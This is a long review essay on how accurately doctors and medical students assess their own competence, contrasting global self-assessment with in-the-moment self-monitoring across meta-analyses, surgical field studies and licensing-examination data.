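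In the other study, Amery and Lapwood asked 17 British general practitioners who worked in children's palliative care to rate their confidence and learning needs in 19 areas. The doctors also kept diaries of needs that arose, and trained researchers reviewed these with them. On the questionnaire, the doctors recognised their needs in biomedical subjects but missed eight of the 11 most important ones, which concerned matters such as ethics, communication and coping. Davis and colleagues counted this as a failure to identify learning needs. But the standard for comparison came largely from the doctors' own diaries, so they had apparently noticed at least some of these needs at work but left them out of their general ratings. The study had only 17 participants and no statistical tests, so it is weak evidence that a questionnaire can miss what doctors notice at work.

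None of the 17 studies tested self-monitoring, because none asked doctors during a case whether they could handle it. The review therefore supports conclusions about global self-assessment and judging a performance afterwards, but it does not estimate how often doctors notice that a case is beyond their ability.

It also does not show that doctors judge specific aspects of their performance better than general ones. Biernat and colleagues had 12 residents assess an actor playing a patient with dementia. The residents then rated their own performance on a checklist, and experienced teachers rated the same encounter. The residents and teachers agreed on six of the seven global items and on none of the 17 specific ones. Fox and colleagues found something similar among 22 new doctors in Britain. The doctors' ratings of their clinical skills agreed well with their supervisors' ratings, but did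 not correlate significantly with their scores when observers tested those skills one by one.

Davis and his co-authors suggest that trainees may learn how their supervisors see them through feedback on broad aspects of their work over time. The agreement may also have arisen because Fox's ratings varied little. If residents and supervisors rate nearly everyone as "good", they will agree about nearly everyone without identifying the weaker doctors. A checklist records whether the resident did a particular thing, which leaves less room for polite agreement. Twelve residents and one simulated patient are too little evidence for a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that a narrower question always gets a more accurate answer.

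### Later averages

Another group reviewed the literature at about the same time for the Best Evidence Medical Education (BEME) series and published its results in 2008. The reviewers covered students and qualified staff in all the clinical professions, and asked the more practical question of whether self-assessment changes how people learn, how they practise or what happens to their patients. They selected 77 of 5,798 papers for analysis. Most of these only compared self-ratings with an external standard, and none linked self-assessment to changes in clinical practice or patients' health. The reviewers therefore reported no pooled figure and could not answer most of their questions. They found some evidence that feedback and explicit criteria make self-assessment more accurate, and that the least competent people judge themselves least accurately.

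Davis and colleagues had left out medical students. Blanch-Hartigan's *Medical students' self-assessment of performance* (2011) presents three meta-analyses of this group. A table in Zell and Krizan's *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014) gives the mean correlation from this work as 0.22, across 30 studies and 4,057 participants.

Zell and Krizan carried out a metasynthesis, averaging the results of 22 meta-analyses that compared people's views of their abilities with test results, grades or ratings by others. The meta-analyses covered areas including academic work, sport, memory and jobs, and the mean correlation was 0.29. All but one of the averages lay between 0.09 and 0.39. The exception was an early analysis of language skills, at 0.63. That figure now looks high, since *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found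 a correlation of 0.466.

The figure for medical students is thus somewhat below the general average. Two other results from the metasynthesis may help to explain why:

| Condition | Mean correlation | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of a specific ability | 0.28 | 7 |
| Judgement of a general ability | 0.18 | 7 |
| Simple task | 0.32 | 2 |
| Highly complex task | 0.20 | 2 |
| Objective scoring | 0.30 | 4 |
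| Scoring by other people's judgement | 0.22 | 4 |
| Self-rating before the task | 0.27 | 4 |
| Self-rating after the task | 0.29 | 4 |

Much of what doctors do is complex, and other people often score it using their own judgement. Zell and Krizan did not formally test these differences, several of which are small, and the same participants may appear in more than one meta-analysis. They also gave every meta-analysis the same weight, whatever its size.

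The difference between specific and general abilities is in the opposite direction from Biernat's result and is based on far more people. But "specific" here only means a narrower ability, and Zell and Krizan's example is shooting free throws as opposed to playing basketball. Someone who rates her ability to shoot free throws is not judging a single throw, just as a doctor who rates her skill at reading electrocardiograms is not judging how she read one patient's.

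The last two rows fit less well with the view that doing a task gives people useful evidence about themselves. Students in the McMaster study judged their test results much more accurately after the test than before it, but the averages in these rows barely differ. Zell and Krizan suggest that people who already think poorly of themselves find the same task harder, which confirms their low opinion. These correlations do not show whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

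### Doctors' ratings compared with their colleagues'

Several later studies compared doctors' self-ratings with ratings from people who work with them. *Self and peer assessment of pediatricians, psychiatrists and medicine specialists* (2006) covered 304 practising specialists, who rated themselves on 38 items and were each rated on the same items by about eight colleagues. The quarter whom colleagues rated lowest overrated themselves by 30 to 40 percentile ranks, and the top quarter underrated themselves by about as much.

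If self-ratings were almost unrelated to colleagues' ratings, regression to the mean would produce errors of about that size at both ends. The study is therefore strong evidence that specialists do not know how their colleagues rank them, but it does not show that the weakest specialists find this especially hard to judge.

Lipsett, Harris and Downing (2011), in *Resident Self-Other Assessor Agreement*, obtained somewhat better results from 62 surgical residents at Johns Hopkins University. Nurses, fellow residents and senior surgeons rated the residents on nine aspects of their work, such as clinical judgement and teamwork. Correlations between these ratings and the residents' own ranged from about 0.25 to 0.49. The reliability of the ratings was above 0.80, which in principle allows correlations up to about 0.89, so unreliable raters cannot explain why the correlations were not higher.

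When the same residents rated their overall performance, every quarter of the group rated themselves too high. On specific skills, only the weakest quarter tended to overestimate, especially compared with the nurses' ratings and in areas such as communication and professionalism. Lipsett and her colleagues take this uneven pattern as a sign that regression is not the whole explanation. The pattern is suggestive, but nurses also used more of the rating scale than other raters did, which alone would widen the gap for the residents they rated lowest.

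Lee and Ross (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Comparison of Resident-Completed and Preceptor-Completed Formative Workplace-Based Assessments*. They analysed 6,863 short notes about how family medicine residents in Canada worked with patients. Residents wrote 1,229 of the notes about themselves, and their supervisors wrote the rest. First-year residents judged themselves competent in 44.5% of their notes, and supervisors judged them competent in 43.5% of theirs. For second-year residents, the figures were 60.6% and 49%.

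Lee and Ross describe the differences as small, but their method could not show whether any individual resident was accurate. They compared residents' notes with supervisors' notes in aggregate, so individual errors could cancel out. The two sets of notes mostly described different encounters, and residents could choose which of their own to record. Resident and supervisor had also discussed the performance before either wrote the note, so many of the self-ratings already contained the supervisor's opinion.

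Self-ratings do not clearly become more accurate as training goes on. In Lee and Ross's data, the gap appeared in the second year. In *Standardized training assessment of residents in obstetrics and gynecology*, a 2025 study, residents and programme directors disagreed during the first three years but not in the fourth. In *Entrustable Professional Activities for Chinese Standardized Residency Training*, directors' scores for 44 residents in children's intensive care rose slowly from year to year, while the residents' own scores showed no clear trend. Davis and colleagues had also found that weak results were about as common among experienced doctors as among trainees.

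Two recent sources concern knowledge rather than performance. In *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, a 2020 survey, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.275 among 405 general practitioners. Few were obviously overconfident, since 64.8% reported low or very low confidence in their answers and their answers were inaccurate. As a group, they knew that they did not know the figures, but their confidence was a poor guide to which of them knew more.

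The most favourable synthesis comes from dentistry. *Practitioner-related factors that may influence knowledge and confidence of TDI management* (2026) reviews research on how dentists treat injuries to children's teeth. Eight studies found that general dentists assessed their own knowledge accurately, and one found that they did not. This count of results has the same weaknesses as the one in JAMA and covers a single narrow subject, but it fits Davis and colleagues' suggestion that self-assessment may work better in highly specialised areas.

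### Weak, moderate or a failure

Later writers have described the JAMA review in different ways. Lipsett and her co-authors wrote that 13 of the 17 studies showed little, no or an inverse relationship, but the correct figure is 13 of 20 comparisons, so they made the result sound worse than it was. A 2025 review, *Enhancing nursing and other healthcare professionals' knowledge of childhood sexual abuse*, lists only the seven positive associations. Regehr's slides for the Centre for Health Education Scholarship (2021) summarize hundreds of articles as showing that self-assessment ability "is generally poor". Fraundorf and colleagues read the reviews by Gordon and by Davis as showing that doctors' self-assessments predict their performance "only weakly to moderately".

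A correlation is easier to judge as a bet. Suppose that someone picks two doctors at random and guesses that the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer. If ratings and performance follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the chance of being right is:

*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

With no correlation, the chance is 50%. With the 0.22 that Blanch-Hartigan found for medical students it is 57%, with Zell and Krizan's general average of 0.29 it is 59%, and with the highest correlation in Lipsett's study it is about 66%. Better measurement would raise the chance a little. In ten meta-analyses that reported correlations both with and without correction for measurement error, the correction raised the mean from 0.27 to 0.35, which corresponds to a chance of 61%.

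"Weak to moderate" is therefore a better description than "failure", though in medicine most of the figures are nearer to weak. Doctors who rate themselves higher do perform slightly better on average, and Leopold's inverse result is unusual. But a medical board that used self-ratings to decide which of two doctors needed more training would be wrong about four times in ten.

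## The new account of self-assessment, 2005 to 2010

In 2005, Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr argued that researchers had spent decades measuring a judgement that doctors rarely need. Their paper, *Self-Assessment in the Health Professions*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. A family doctor can work a whole day without rating her own ability. She does have to notice when a patient's headache is unlike the hundreds of harmless ones she has seen, and then take longer over it, look something up or ask someone. If she does this reliably, it matters little to her patients whether she knows how she ranks among her colleagues.

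Fraundorf and colleagues report that Ward, Gruppen and Regehr had already argued in 2002 that knowing when to stop and seek help matters more than judging one's skills precisely. Eva and Regehr built this idea into a new set of definitions. Lenora, Abubshait and Ayyan quote the 2008 version in *Education Theory Made Practical*, a primer for medical teachers. Self-assessment kept its traditional meaning of "personal, unguided reflection on performance", which people use to summarise what they know and can do. Self-monitoring became a separate term for the judgement a doctor makes during a case. "Self-directed assessment seeking" meant deliberately going to outside sources to find out how well one is doing.

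Eva and Regehr recommended that doctors use outside sources to decide what to learn. In a 2006 paper for orthopaedic surgeons, they challenged the assumption that professionals can find the gaps in their knowledge by looking inward. Even doctors who find a gap may not fill it, which Lenora and colleagues count as another weakness of the traditional model. Fraundorf and his co-authors review mixed laboratory evidence on this point. People often choose to study what they think they know least well, and those who concentrate on difficult material end up knowing more. But people also favour topics that interest them, even when they know an upcoming task requires something else.

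Fraundorf and colleagues suggest that the ability Eva and Regehr had in mind corresponds to resolution, since a doctor has to pick out the cases that need more care. But she also needs a sensible threshold for when to slow down. Even a doctor with perfect resolution, who is 90% confident when right and 70% confident when wrong, will catch none of her errors if she looks things up only when her confidence is below 60%. To set that threshold, she needs some idea of how often she is wrong.

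### "I'll never play professional football"

An obvious objection to this pessimism about global self-assessment is that people do know some of their limits. Most adults know that they could not play professional football, and psychiatrists know that they cannot replace a heart valve. Eva and Regehr took the title of their 2008 paper from this objection, calling it one of the "fallacies of self-assessment".

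Regehr answers it in his lecture slides with a table of four boxes. The columns show whether a person is weak or strong at something, and the rows show what the person believes. He puts football and singing in the box for weaknesses he knows about, and giving talks in the box for strengths he knows about. The other two boxes, for weaknesses he takes for strengths and strengths he takes for weaknesses, contain only question marks, because anyone who could name an example would no longer be mistaken about it. A person who searches his memory for evidence that he knows himself will therefore find only successes. In the final version of the table, question marks replace the talks too, because the people who come up to him afterwards "always say nice things".

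The table explains why examples cannot settle the question, but it does not show how much belongs in the two boxes with question marks. Only comparisons with an external measure can do that, and they give a weak correlation. A simple model shows how this can be true even though people are right about football. If errors in self-ratings are unrelated to real skill, then:

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

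Here *s* is the standard deviation of real skill in the group and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors. A correlation of 0.29, the overall average that Zell and Krizan found, means that the errors are about 3.3 times as widely spread as the skill. In a group whose skill varied five times as much, such as one that mixed professional footballers with people who have never kicked a ball, errors of the same size would produce a correlation of 0.83. Doctors who have passed the same examinations are much more alike in skill, so an error that would not matter in the football group can lead a doctor at the bottom of her group to rate herself at the top.

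The football examples are also the ones where self-assessment is least needed. Hospital rules keep a psychiatrist from operating on heart valves, whatever she thinks of her own ability. The dangerous mistakes happen closer to a doctor's usual work, where she has some relevant skill and no rule requires her to stop.

Regehr adds that poor self-assessment is "a WE problem", although nearly everyone regards it as other people's problem. He does not treat it as a fixed trait of certain individuals. People judge themselves more accurately in areas where they excel than in areas where they are weak, so an excellent surgeon may be wrong about how well she explains risks to patients. If he is right, training a few selected doctors to assess themselves would miss most of the problem.

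### What an overall judgement requires

Suppose a doctor wants to rate her skill at diagnosing chest pain. She has to remember past cases, combine them into one impression and compare it with some standard, all without letting her wish to be a good doctor affect the answer.

The cases a doctor remembers are a poor sample, since she never learned the outcome of many of them. Her sense of how much she knows is also unreliable. Asher Koriat, a psychologist who studies how people judge their own memory, found that confidence depends strongly on how much information comes to mind, whether or not it is right. A doctor who can recall a great deal about chest pain may feel well informed even if half of it is out of date. She may also allow too little for forgetting. When Koriat and his colleagues asked people how much they would remember after a year, the estimates were no lower than those for a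 week. The estimates changed only when the question contained the word "forgetting".

A physician assessing herself then needs a standard, and nobody has told her which to use. She could compare herself with her colleagues, with current guidelines or with the doctor she was five years ago. If she is quick and a colleague is thorough, each can rate herself above average by giving most weight to her own strength.

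The wish to think well of oneself is hard to separate from these other difficulties. Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, distinguish the observed effect, that people view themselves too favourably, from a motive to do so. A doctor who never hears about her mistakes may overrate herself without that motive. But some behaviour looks defensive. Lenora and colleagues describe Adam, an invented first-year resident who blames his poor evaluations on lack of sleep, patients who were "poor historians" and a run of unusual diseases. Each excuse could be true of a single shift, but Regehr parodies the pattern as "It's a one time thing it just happens a lot."

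Dunning, Heath and Suls (2004), in *Flawed Self-Assessment*, report that other people's predictions of how someone will do are sometimes more accurate than that person's own. Other people have less information about the person, but they also have less reason to make excuses for him or her.

Thinking about more cases does not necessarily make self-assessment more accurate, because random errors about single cases tend to cancel out over a large number, but a general tendency to be too confident or too cautious does not. In a hypothetical group of doctors, each is 25 percentage points more confident when right than when wrong. Their success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their general level of confidence differs from their success rate by errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The formula above then gives a correlation of 0.32 between overall confidence and success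 (5/√250), about as weak as the correlations in the literature, although every doctor in the group has useful doubts about particular cases. The wish to think well of oneself lowers the correlation only to the extent that it affects some people more than others.

Eva and Regehr wrote of two distinct processes, but a single source of confidence could produce both results if it rises and falls sensibly from case to case while its overall level differs from person to person. Doctors need not, then, have one good faculty and one bad one. *Calibration Research* (2012), an article on how learners judge their own performance, also separates global judgements from those about single answers, and treats the relation between them as not yet established.

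### What a doctor can use during a case

A doctor in the middle of a case can notice that the diagnosis was slow to come, that one blood result does not fit, or that the patient is not responding to a drug that should have worked by now. She does not have to remember or average anything. The standard is also clearer, because she is asking whether she can manage this patient, not how she compares with anyone else.

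Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens supplied the framework that psychologists use for such judgements. They divided thinking into two levels. At the lower level, a person remembers, reasons and solves problems. At the upper level, the person keeps a simplified picture of how that work is going. Monitoring is the upward flow of information, which updates the picture, and control is the downward flow, which changes the work.

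Fraundorf and colleagues report that people are generally more likely to seek help when their confidence is low, but sometimes do not seek it even then. Asking takes time, and colleagues or supervisors may think less of the person who asks. A junior doctor who knows she cannot manage a case may still decide not to wake her consultant at three in the morning. A consultant who did not mind being woken might help her patient, but better self-monitoring would not, because she already knows she needs help.

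Koriat and Morris Goldsmith tested both parts together in an experiment on general knowledge. At first, participants could leave any question blank, and they lost money for wrong answers but not for blanks. The researchers then made them answer every question. Participants were much less likely to be right on the questions they had left blank, so they had known fairly well which answers to withhold.

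In similar experiments, people could give a vaguer answer when they were unsure, such as saying that the Berlin Wall fell between 1985 and 1995 rather than in 1989. They used this option sensibly too. A doctor does the same when she tells a patient that an infection will clear up in two to eight weeks rather than in five.

Koriat argued that people infer how strong a piece of knowledge is from cues rather than observing it directly in memory. His best evidence comes from questions that most people get wrong in the same way. For example, many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the name comes to mind easily because the city is familiar. On questions like these, the more confident people are in an answer, the less likely it is to be correct, which would not happen if they could observe the strength of their knowledge directly.

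On this view, self-monitoring works when the cues are accurate, as they usually are. People remember more, and more quickly, about subjects they know well. However, the cues can be wrong in a particular case, and a doctor may get no warning when they are.

### When the cues mislead

The cue that psychologists have studied most is fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in or bring to mind. In laboratory experiments, people expected to remember words better when the words were larger, louder or easier to see, but none of these changes affected how much they remembered. Students think they have learned more from a lecturer who stands upright and makes eye contact, even when they have not. In another experiment, people felt better able to retain information from web pages that loaded faster.

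Some of these results may occur because people believe that large type is more memorable, rather than because they rely on a feeling of ease. Fraundorf and his co-authors regard the matter as unsettled, but they note that fluency also affects judgements in cases where people's stated beliefs do not. When experimenters have told participants that fluency is misleading and asked them to ignore it, the participants have only partly managed to do so.

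Experiments on timing further test the idea that judgements made close to the task are better. In a typical experiment, people study a list of items and rate how likely they are to remember each one later. Psychologists call these ratings judgements of learning. In a meta-analysis, Matthew Rhodes and Sarah Tauber found that ratings made straight after study correlated 0.42 with later performance, while ratings made after a delay correlated 0.75. These figures measure resolution, so they cannot be compared with the correlations between doctors' self-ratings and their examination scores.

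The usual explanation is that an item someone has just studied is still in working memory, the small store of things a person currently has in mind, so it feels easy to recall. After a delay, the person has to retrieve the item from long-term memory, and whether they succeed is good evidence of how they will do on the later test. The accuracy of a judgement therefore depends on how closely its cues match whatever will decide success. Judging soon after the experience does not guarantee accuracy, and in this case it made the judgements less accurate.

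In the experiments, people predict what they will remember later. The results do not show that self-monitoring is inaccurate, because a doctor with a patient needs to judge whether she is right at that moment. But they apply directly to continuing education. A doctor who fills in a confidence form at the end of a course rates her knowledge when it feels strongest and when her rating is least predictive of what she will know next year.

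The advice to look things up also has a drawback. In several studies, people who had used the internet or another outside source came to overestimate what they knew themselves, although one attempt to repeat the finding failed. A doctor who consults a reference work ten times a day is responding well to her doubts about each case, but she may finish the day overestimating how much she remembers. This does little harm if she will always have the same reference work to hand.

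Doctors often think of the right diagnosis within moments of meeting a patient, and they are usually right to trust it. But a wrong diagnosis can come to mind just as fluently, and if the doctor feels no doubt, a theory of safety based on noticing doubt offers no protection.

### Reflection-in-action and mindful practice

The idea that professionals think critically while they work is older than these experiments. Donald Schön, an American philosopher who studied professional work, described it in *The Reflective Practitioner* in 1983. He distinguished reflection-on-action, which is thinking about a piece of work afterwards, from reflection-in-action, which happens while the work can still change. In his account, skilled people act mostly without deliberation until something surprises them. They then ask what is going on, try a small change and watch what happens. For example, an experienced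 nurse who cannot find a vein where she expects one moves the arm, feels again and revises her idea of where the vein runs.

Eva and Regehr drew on this distinction to make their own. Schön used detailed case studies of professionals such as architects and psychotherapists to examine how they handle problems that their training did not cover. His book describes well what self-monitoring looks like when it works, but it does not estimate how reliable it is or how often professionals fail to be surprised when they should be.

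In *Self-monitoring in clinical practice* (2008), Ronald Epstein, Daniel Siegel and Jordan Silberman draw on the study of attention to contrast "mindful practice" with working on "automatic pilot". A doctor who attends to her own thoughts and feelings as she works may catch a technical error or biased reasoning in time to correct it. She may also notice that a patient irritates her and that she is about to end the consultation too soon.

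Because their definition of self-monitoring covers more than knowing the subject, Epstein and his co-authors propose training habits of mind, whereas a narrower definition would suggest teaching more medicine to a doctor who misses her errors. The habits are treating familiar information as if it were new, regarding facts as conditional, looking at a situation from several points of view and holding off judgement. They could help against fluency, because a doctor who routinely asks what else an illness might be will check even when she feels no doubt.

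The proposal was largely speculative, and its authors called their article a preliminary exploration. They cited research on changes in the brain during mental training, but such changes do not show that doctors would catch more misdiagnoses. Constant self-questioning would also be impractical, because a doctor with 30 patients to see cannot treat every sore throat as a new phenomenon. Eva and Regehr were trying to explain how doctors decide which cases deserve the effort.

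### Surgeons who slow down

Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon in Toronto, studied how experienced surgeons make that decision during operations. *Slowing Down When You Should* (2007), which she wrote with Regehr and others, disputed the common view that expertise is a set of skills made automatic by practice. Automatic skills free surgeons' attention, but surgeons must also recognise when the routine is no longer safe and switch to a slower, more effortful way of working.

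Moulton and her colleagues then interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties and watched surgeons operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. They published the main results in 2010. The interviews were open-ended, and the researchers developed their categories from the surgeons' answers and their own observations. This method suits a subject nobody has described before, but it cannot show how common each kind of behaviour is.

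The surgeons planned some of the moments when they slowed down. For example, a surgeon might see on a scan that a tumour lay close to a large blood vessel, and decide the day before to take particular care at that point. At other times they slowed down in response to something unexpected during the operation, such as bleeding or anatomy that did not look as it should.

Slowing down also took several forms. At one extreme, a surgeon stopped operating to think or to call a colleague. More often she removed a distraction, such as music, or withdrew from a conversation to concentrate. The slightest form was a brief adjustment during a routine step, which an onlooker could easily miss. Moulton and her colleagues also described "drifting", in which a surgeon carries on automatically although the situation calls for more attention.

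These studies extended the argument to real operations, which have consequences for patients. They also complicate the division between global self-assessment and self-monitoring. A surgeon who plans to slow down near a blood vessel is judging one specific case, but she does so before she has any cues from the operation. She draws on what she knows about such operations in general and about the steps that have given her trouble. If that knowledge is wrong, she may plan to slow down in the wrong place. Global self-assessment can thus affect what happens during a case, even if the surgeon never puts it into words.

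The main weakness of the evidence is that surgeons can describe only the warnings they noticed. A surgeon who missed a sign of trouble, and whose patient recovered anyway, has nothing to report in an interview. An observer may see her slow down, but often cannot tell whether she should have done so earlier. Moulton's work therefore shows that experienced surgeons monitor themselves and act on what they notice, but not what share of the dangerous moments they catch. To measure that share, researchers need tasks with known answers, so they can count the errors that people miss. Eva and Regehr (2010), in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, used such tasks to compare the two judgements in the same people.

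## Experiments that compared global self-assessment with self-monitoring

In 2007, Eva and Regehr published a test of their theory that used general-knowledge questions. Such questions are useful for counting missed errors because they have known answers and nobody can answer them all. A computer presented the questions, and participants had to produce the answers themselves rather than choose from a list. They were to answer only when they felt confident and otherwise to pass, and the computer timed each decision. At the end, they gave their best guess to each question they had passed on. They also estimated their total score, the traditional measure of global self-assessment.

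Without the forced guesses, a researcher would know that someone had passed on 20 questions but not whether she would have got them wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith had used the same two rounds, but with money at stake. Eva and Regehr simply told people to pass when unsure.

The option to pass also makes the task more like ordinary life. Ackerman (2026) points out in *Its Time to Opt Out* that almost all research on how people regulate their thinking has required a real answer to every question. In those studies, typing "no idea" counts as a failure to cooperate, even though admitting the same thing and then calling a specialist is part of a doctor's job.

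Participants in the 2007 experiment took longer on questions they answered wrong, and they tended to pass on questions they would have got wrong. When they chose which subjects to answer questions on, the order of their choices matched how well they did in each. Yet their estimates of their total scores correlated poorly with their actual scores.

Eva and Regehr found the same divergence in two studies they published in 2010. Participants' performance was only weakly related to their global self-assessments, but it was strongly related to whether they answered or deferred, how long they took to decide, and how confident they said they were in their answers.

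The two results are compatible, because people can differ in how bold they are in general and still have useful doubts about particular questions.

### A licensing examination

Because little depends on a trivia quiz, McConnell and colleagues (2012) looked for the same signs in a high-stakes examination, Part I of the Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examination. Medical students in Canada usually take it at the end of medical school, before they begin supervised practice. The researchers analysed the records of 3,597 candidates, who each answered 196 five-option multiple-choice questions. For 120 of these, the computer adjusted the difficulty to the candidate's performance up to that point.

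The researchers inferred doubt from how long a question stayed on the screen, whether the candidate flagged it to return to, and whether she changed her first answer. They did not ask candidates how confident they were. They classified questions as correct or incorrect by the first answer, because a candidate who corrects an error has shown that she noticed it. Classifying by the final answer gave the same pattern.

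| Sign of doubt | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the question | 56.5 seconds | 68.3 seconds |
| Flagged | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Changed | 8.4% | 24.0% |

All the differences are in the direction the theory predicts, and the samples are far too large for chance to explain them. The difference in time was also consistent across candidates. The reported effect sizes, which correspond to the average difference divided by its standard deviation across candidates, were 2.17 for the strongest group and 1.20 for the weakest. If the individual differences follow a bell curve, about 98% of the strongest group and 88% of the weakest spent longer, on average, on questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

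The result for time also appears outside examinations of this kind. Norman and colleagues reported in 1989 that doctors took longer to diagnose skin conditions when their diagnosis was wrong.

### What a flag was worth

A difference can be consistent across people and still be of little use for finding errors. Candidates flagged only 10% of their wrong first answers, so about nine in ten errors went unflagged. What a flag is worth also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If that share is 30%, then:

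*P*(wrong, if flagged) = (0.30 × 0.100) / (0.30 × 0.100 + 0.70 × 0.058) ≈ 0.42

In a set of 100 answers, the candidate would flag 3 of her 30 errors and about 4 of her 70 correct answers. A flagged answer would be wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 30% for an answer picked at random. An unflagged answer would be wrong 29% of the time, so the absence of a flag would provide almost no information.

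This calculation is only illustrative, because the published overall rates appear to be unweighted averages of three ability groups. High scorers flagged 12.4% of questions, borderline candidates 7.3% and low scorers 4.2%. The simple average is 8.0%, close to the 7.9% midpoint between the overall rates for right and wrong answers. But high scorers made up 61% of the candidates, and an average weighted by group size would be about 10%.

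Changing an answer was a better sign of error than flagging it. On the same assumptions, a first answer that the candidate later changed would have been wrong about 55% of the time. Even so, candidates flagged or changed at most 34% of their wrong answers, and fewer if they both flagged and changed some of them.

The candidates probably doubted more answers than they flagged. Someone who doubts an answer can spend longer on it right away and then move on without flagging it. Someone who has never heard of the drug in a question knows she is guessing but gains nothing by coming back to it. A low rate of flagging is therefore weak evidence that candidates feel no doubt, and better evidence of how often doubt leads them to flag a question when flagging is optional.

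### Strong candidates and weak ones

For all three signs, the difference between right and wrong answers was largest among high scorers and smallest among low scorers. For flagging, for example, the effect sizes were 0.84 for high scorers, 0.59 for borderline candidates and 0.45 for low scorers. This fits the "double curse", the idea that people who know less are also worse at spotting their mistakes. But low scorers still had some awareness of their errors, because they too spent longer on wrong answers and flagged and changed them more often.

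Part of the gap between the groups may come from how often they flag questions in general. High scorers flagged about three times as many questions as low scorers, and a person who rarely flags questions cannot show a large difference in flagging rates between right and wrong answers. Suppose two candidates both flag wrong answers 1.7 times as often as right ones, but one flags 1% of her right answers and the other 10%. The difference is 0.7 percentage points for the first and 7 for the second, although a flag from either is an equally good sign of error if their scores are the same.

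McConnell and her colleagues suggested that the high scorers were competent in more areas of medicine and so had more opportunity to show good self-monitoring. They thought this more likely than the high scorers having a better general ability to self-monitor.

The researchers also examined whether the differences were stable enough to distinguish candidates. They calculated each person's index (the average on wrong answers minus the average on right ones) separately in six areas, such as surgery and psychiatry, and checked whether people ranked similarly across areas. A reliability of 1 would mean perfect consistency.

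| Measure | Reliability, one area | Reliability, all six areas |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Flagging | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Answer changing | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Examination score | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The columns are related by a standard formula for combining *k* areas, each with reliability *r*:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, the response-time index would need about 40 areas of about 33 questions each, or more than 1,300 questions, to reach a reliability of 0.80. Response time can therefore show that a group slows down when it is likely to be wrong, but it is almost useless for identifying the individuals who do not slow down.

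The figures for flagging and changing answers look good enough to use, but they too may partly reflect habit. A candidate who never flags anything scores zero in all six areas, and that consistency doesn't show whether she recognises her errors. The correlations between the three measures were also very low, from 0.04 to 0.21. Candidates whose flags distinguished well between right and wrong answers were hardly more likely than others to show the same in their timing or changes, so it would be a mistake to treat any one index as a measure of a doctor's skill at self-monitoring.

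### Medical students who were asked about their doubts

Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012), in *Influences on medical students’ self‐regulated learning after test completion*, again tested explicit deferral, this time with 67 medical students. They told the students to attempt only the multiple-choice questions they felt confident about, then asked for their best answers to the ones they had deferred. The students got 71% of the attempted questions right and 40% of the deferred ones. Their average confidence was 70 when they were right and 46 when they were wrong.

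How many errors this would catch depends on how often students defer. If they had deferred a third of the questions, those questions would have included about half of all their errors. The licensing candidates flagged only 10% of their errors, and the difference may be due mainly to the instructions. Agrawal's students had to make a decision about every question, whereas licensing candidates didn't have to use the flag button at all.

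The students could then look through the test with the correct answers marked. They spent an average of 8.3 seconds on questions they had got wrong and 4.0 seconds on those they had got right. They paid particular attention to questions where their decision to attempt or defer did not match the result, such as those they had chosen to attempt but got wrong. Self-monitoring can therefore guide learning as well as prevent errors, but only if somebody supplies the correct answers.

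Other researchers have found similar results with clinical material. Kämmer and colleagues cite a 2015 study of learning to read radiographs, by Pusic and others, as one in which people were more confident when they were right. Kämmer and colleagues also report that *Accuracy of self-monitoring* (Hautz, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) found that confidence matched performance more closely in students who were further along in their training. Two other studies had found the same, but all three covered only narrow areas of medicine or used a single measure.

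Kämmer and her co-authors used a test of 200 multiple-choice questions that covered all the major medical disciplines. Students at Charité University Hospital in Berlin took it at the start of each semester, and the analysis used 394,032 answers from 2,498 students in ten semesters. The students were right on 86% of the answers they called "very sure", 61% of those they called "fairly sure" and 41% of those they called guesses. Choosing at random would have given 22.5% correct answers. The scale had nothing between guessing and "fairly sure", so students with a slight preference for one answer may have called it a guess.

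The Berlin students showed the same pattern as the Canadians, but the differences were much smaller. They spent about 38 seconds on wrong first answers and 35 on right ones, and changed 3.2% of the wrong ones and 1.0% of the right ones. Students in both countries changed wrong answers about three times as often as right ones, but the difference was 15.6 percentage points in the Canadian licensing examination and only 2.2 in Berlin, where the test did not count towards a pass or fail. The Canadians may have had more reason to check their work, so the larger difference does not show that they were seven times better at self-monitoring.

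Kämmer and her colleagues expected students to monitor themselves better as they learned more. The share of correct answers rose from 57% in the second semester to 71% in the tenth, but *D*, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, hardly changed (0.24 and 0.25). Only the first semester stood out, probably because those students did not yet know how to use the test. The difference in response time, however, increased from 2.7 seconds in the second semester to 5.1 in the tenth.

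Although *D* was stable, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.30 in the second semester to 0.52 in the tenth on a scale from 0 to 1, which matters for safety. Final-year students were almost as confident when wrong as second-semester students were when right (0.54). Accuracy on "very sure" answers stayed about the same after the first semester, but students used that rating twice as often, so the share of all errors made with full confidence rose from roughly 8% to 23%. The older students made fewer errors, but any system that relied on doubt would have missed a larger proportion of their errors. The older and younger students were different people, however, so the figures do not show how any individual developed.

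Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson (2020), in *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty*, proposed a standard that takes account of this problem. To self-monitor adequately, a student must be right more often as her certainty rises. When she is highly certain, she must also be right at least as often as her classmates are at that level of certainty. A student who is right on 20%, 40% and 60% of her answers at three increasing levels of certainty meets the first condition, but fails the second if her classmates' most certain answers are right 85% of the time.

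*D* would not detect that failure. Both conditions matter because a doctor usually acts on her most certain judgements without checking them.

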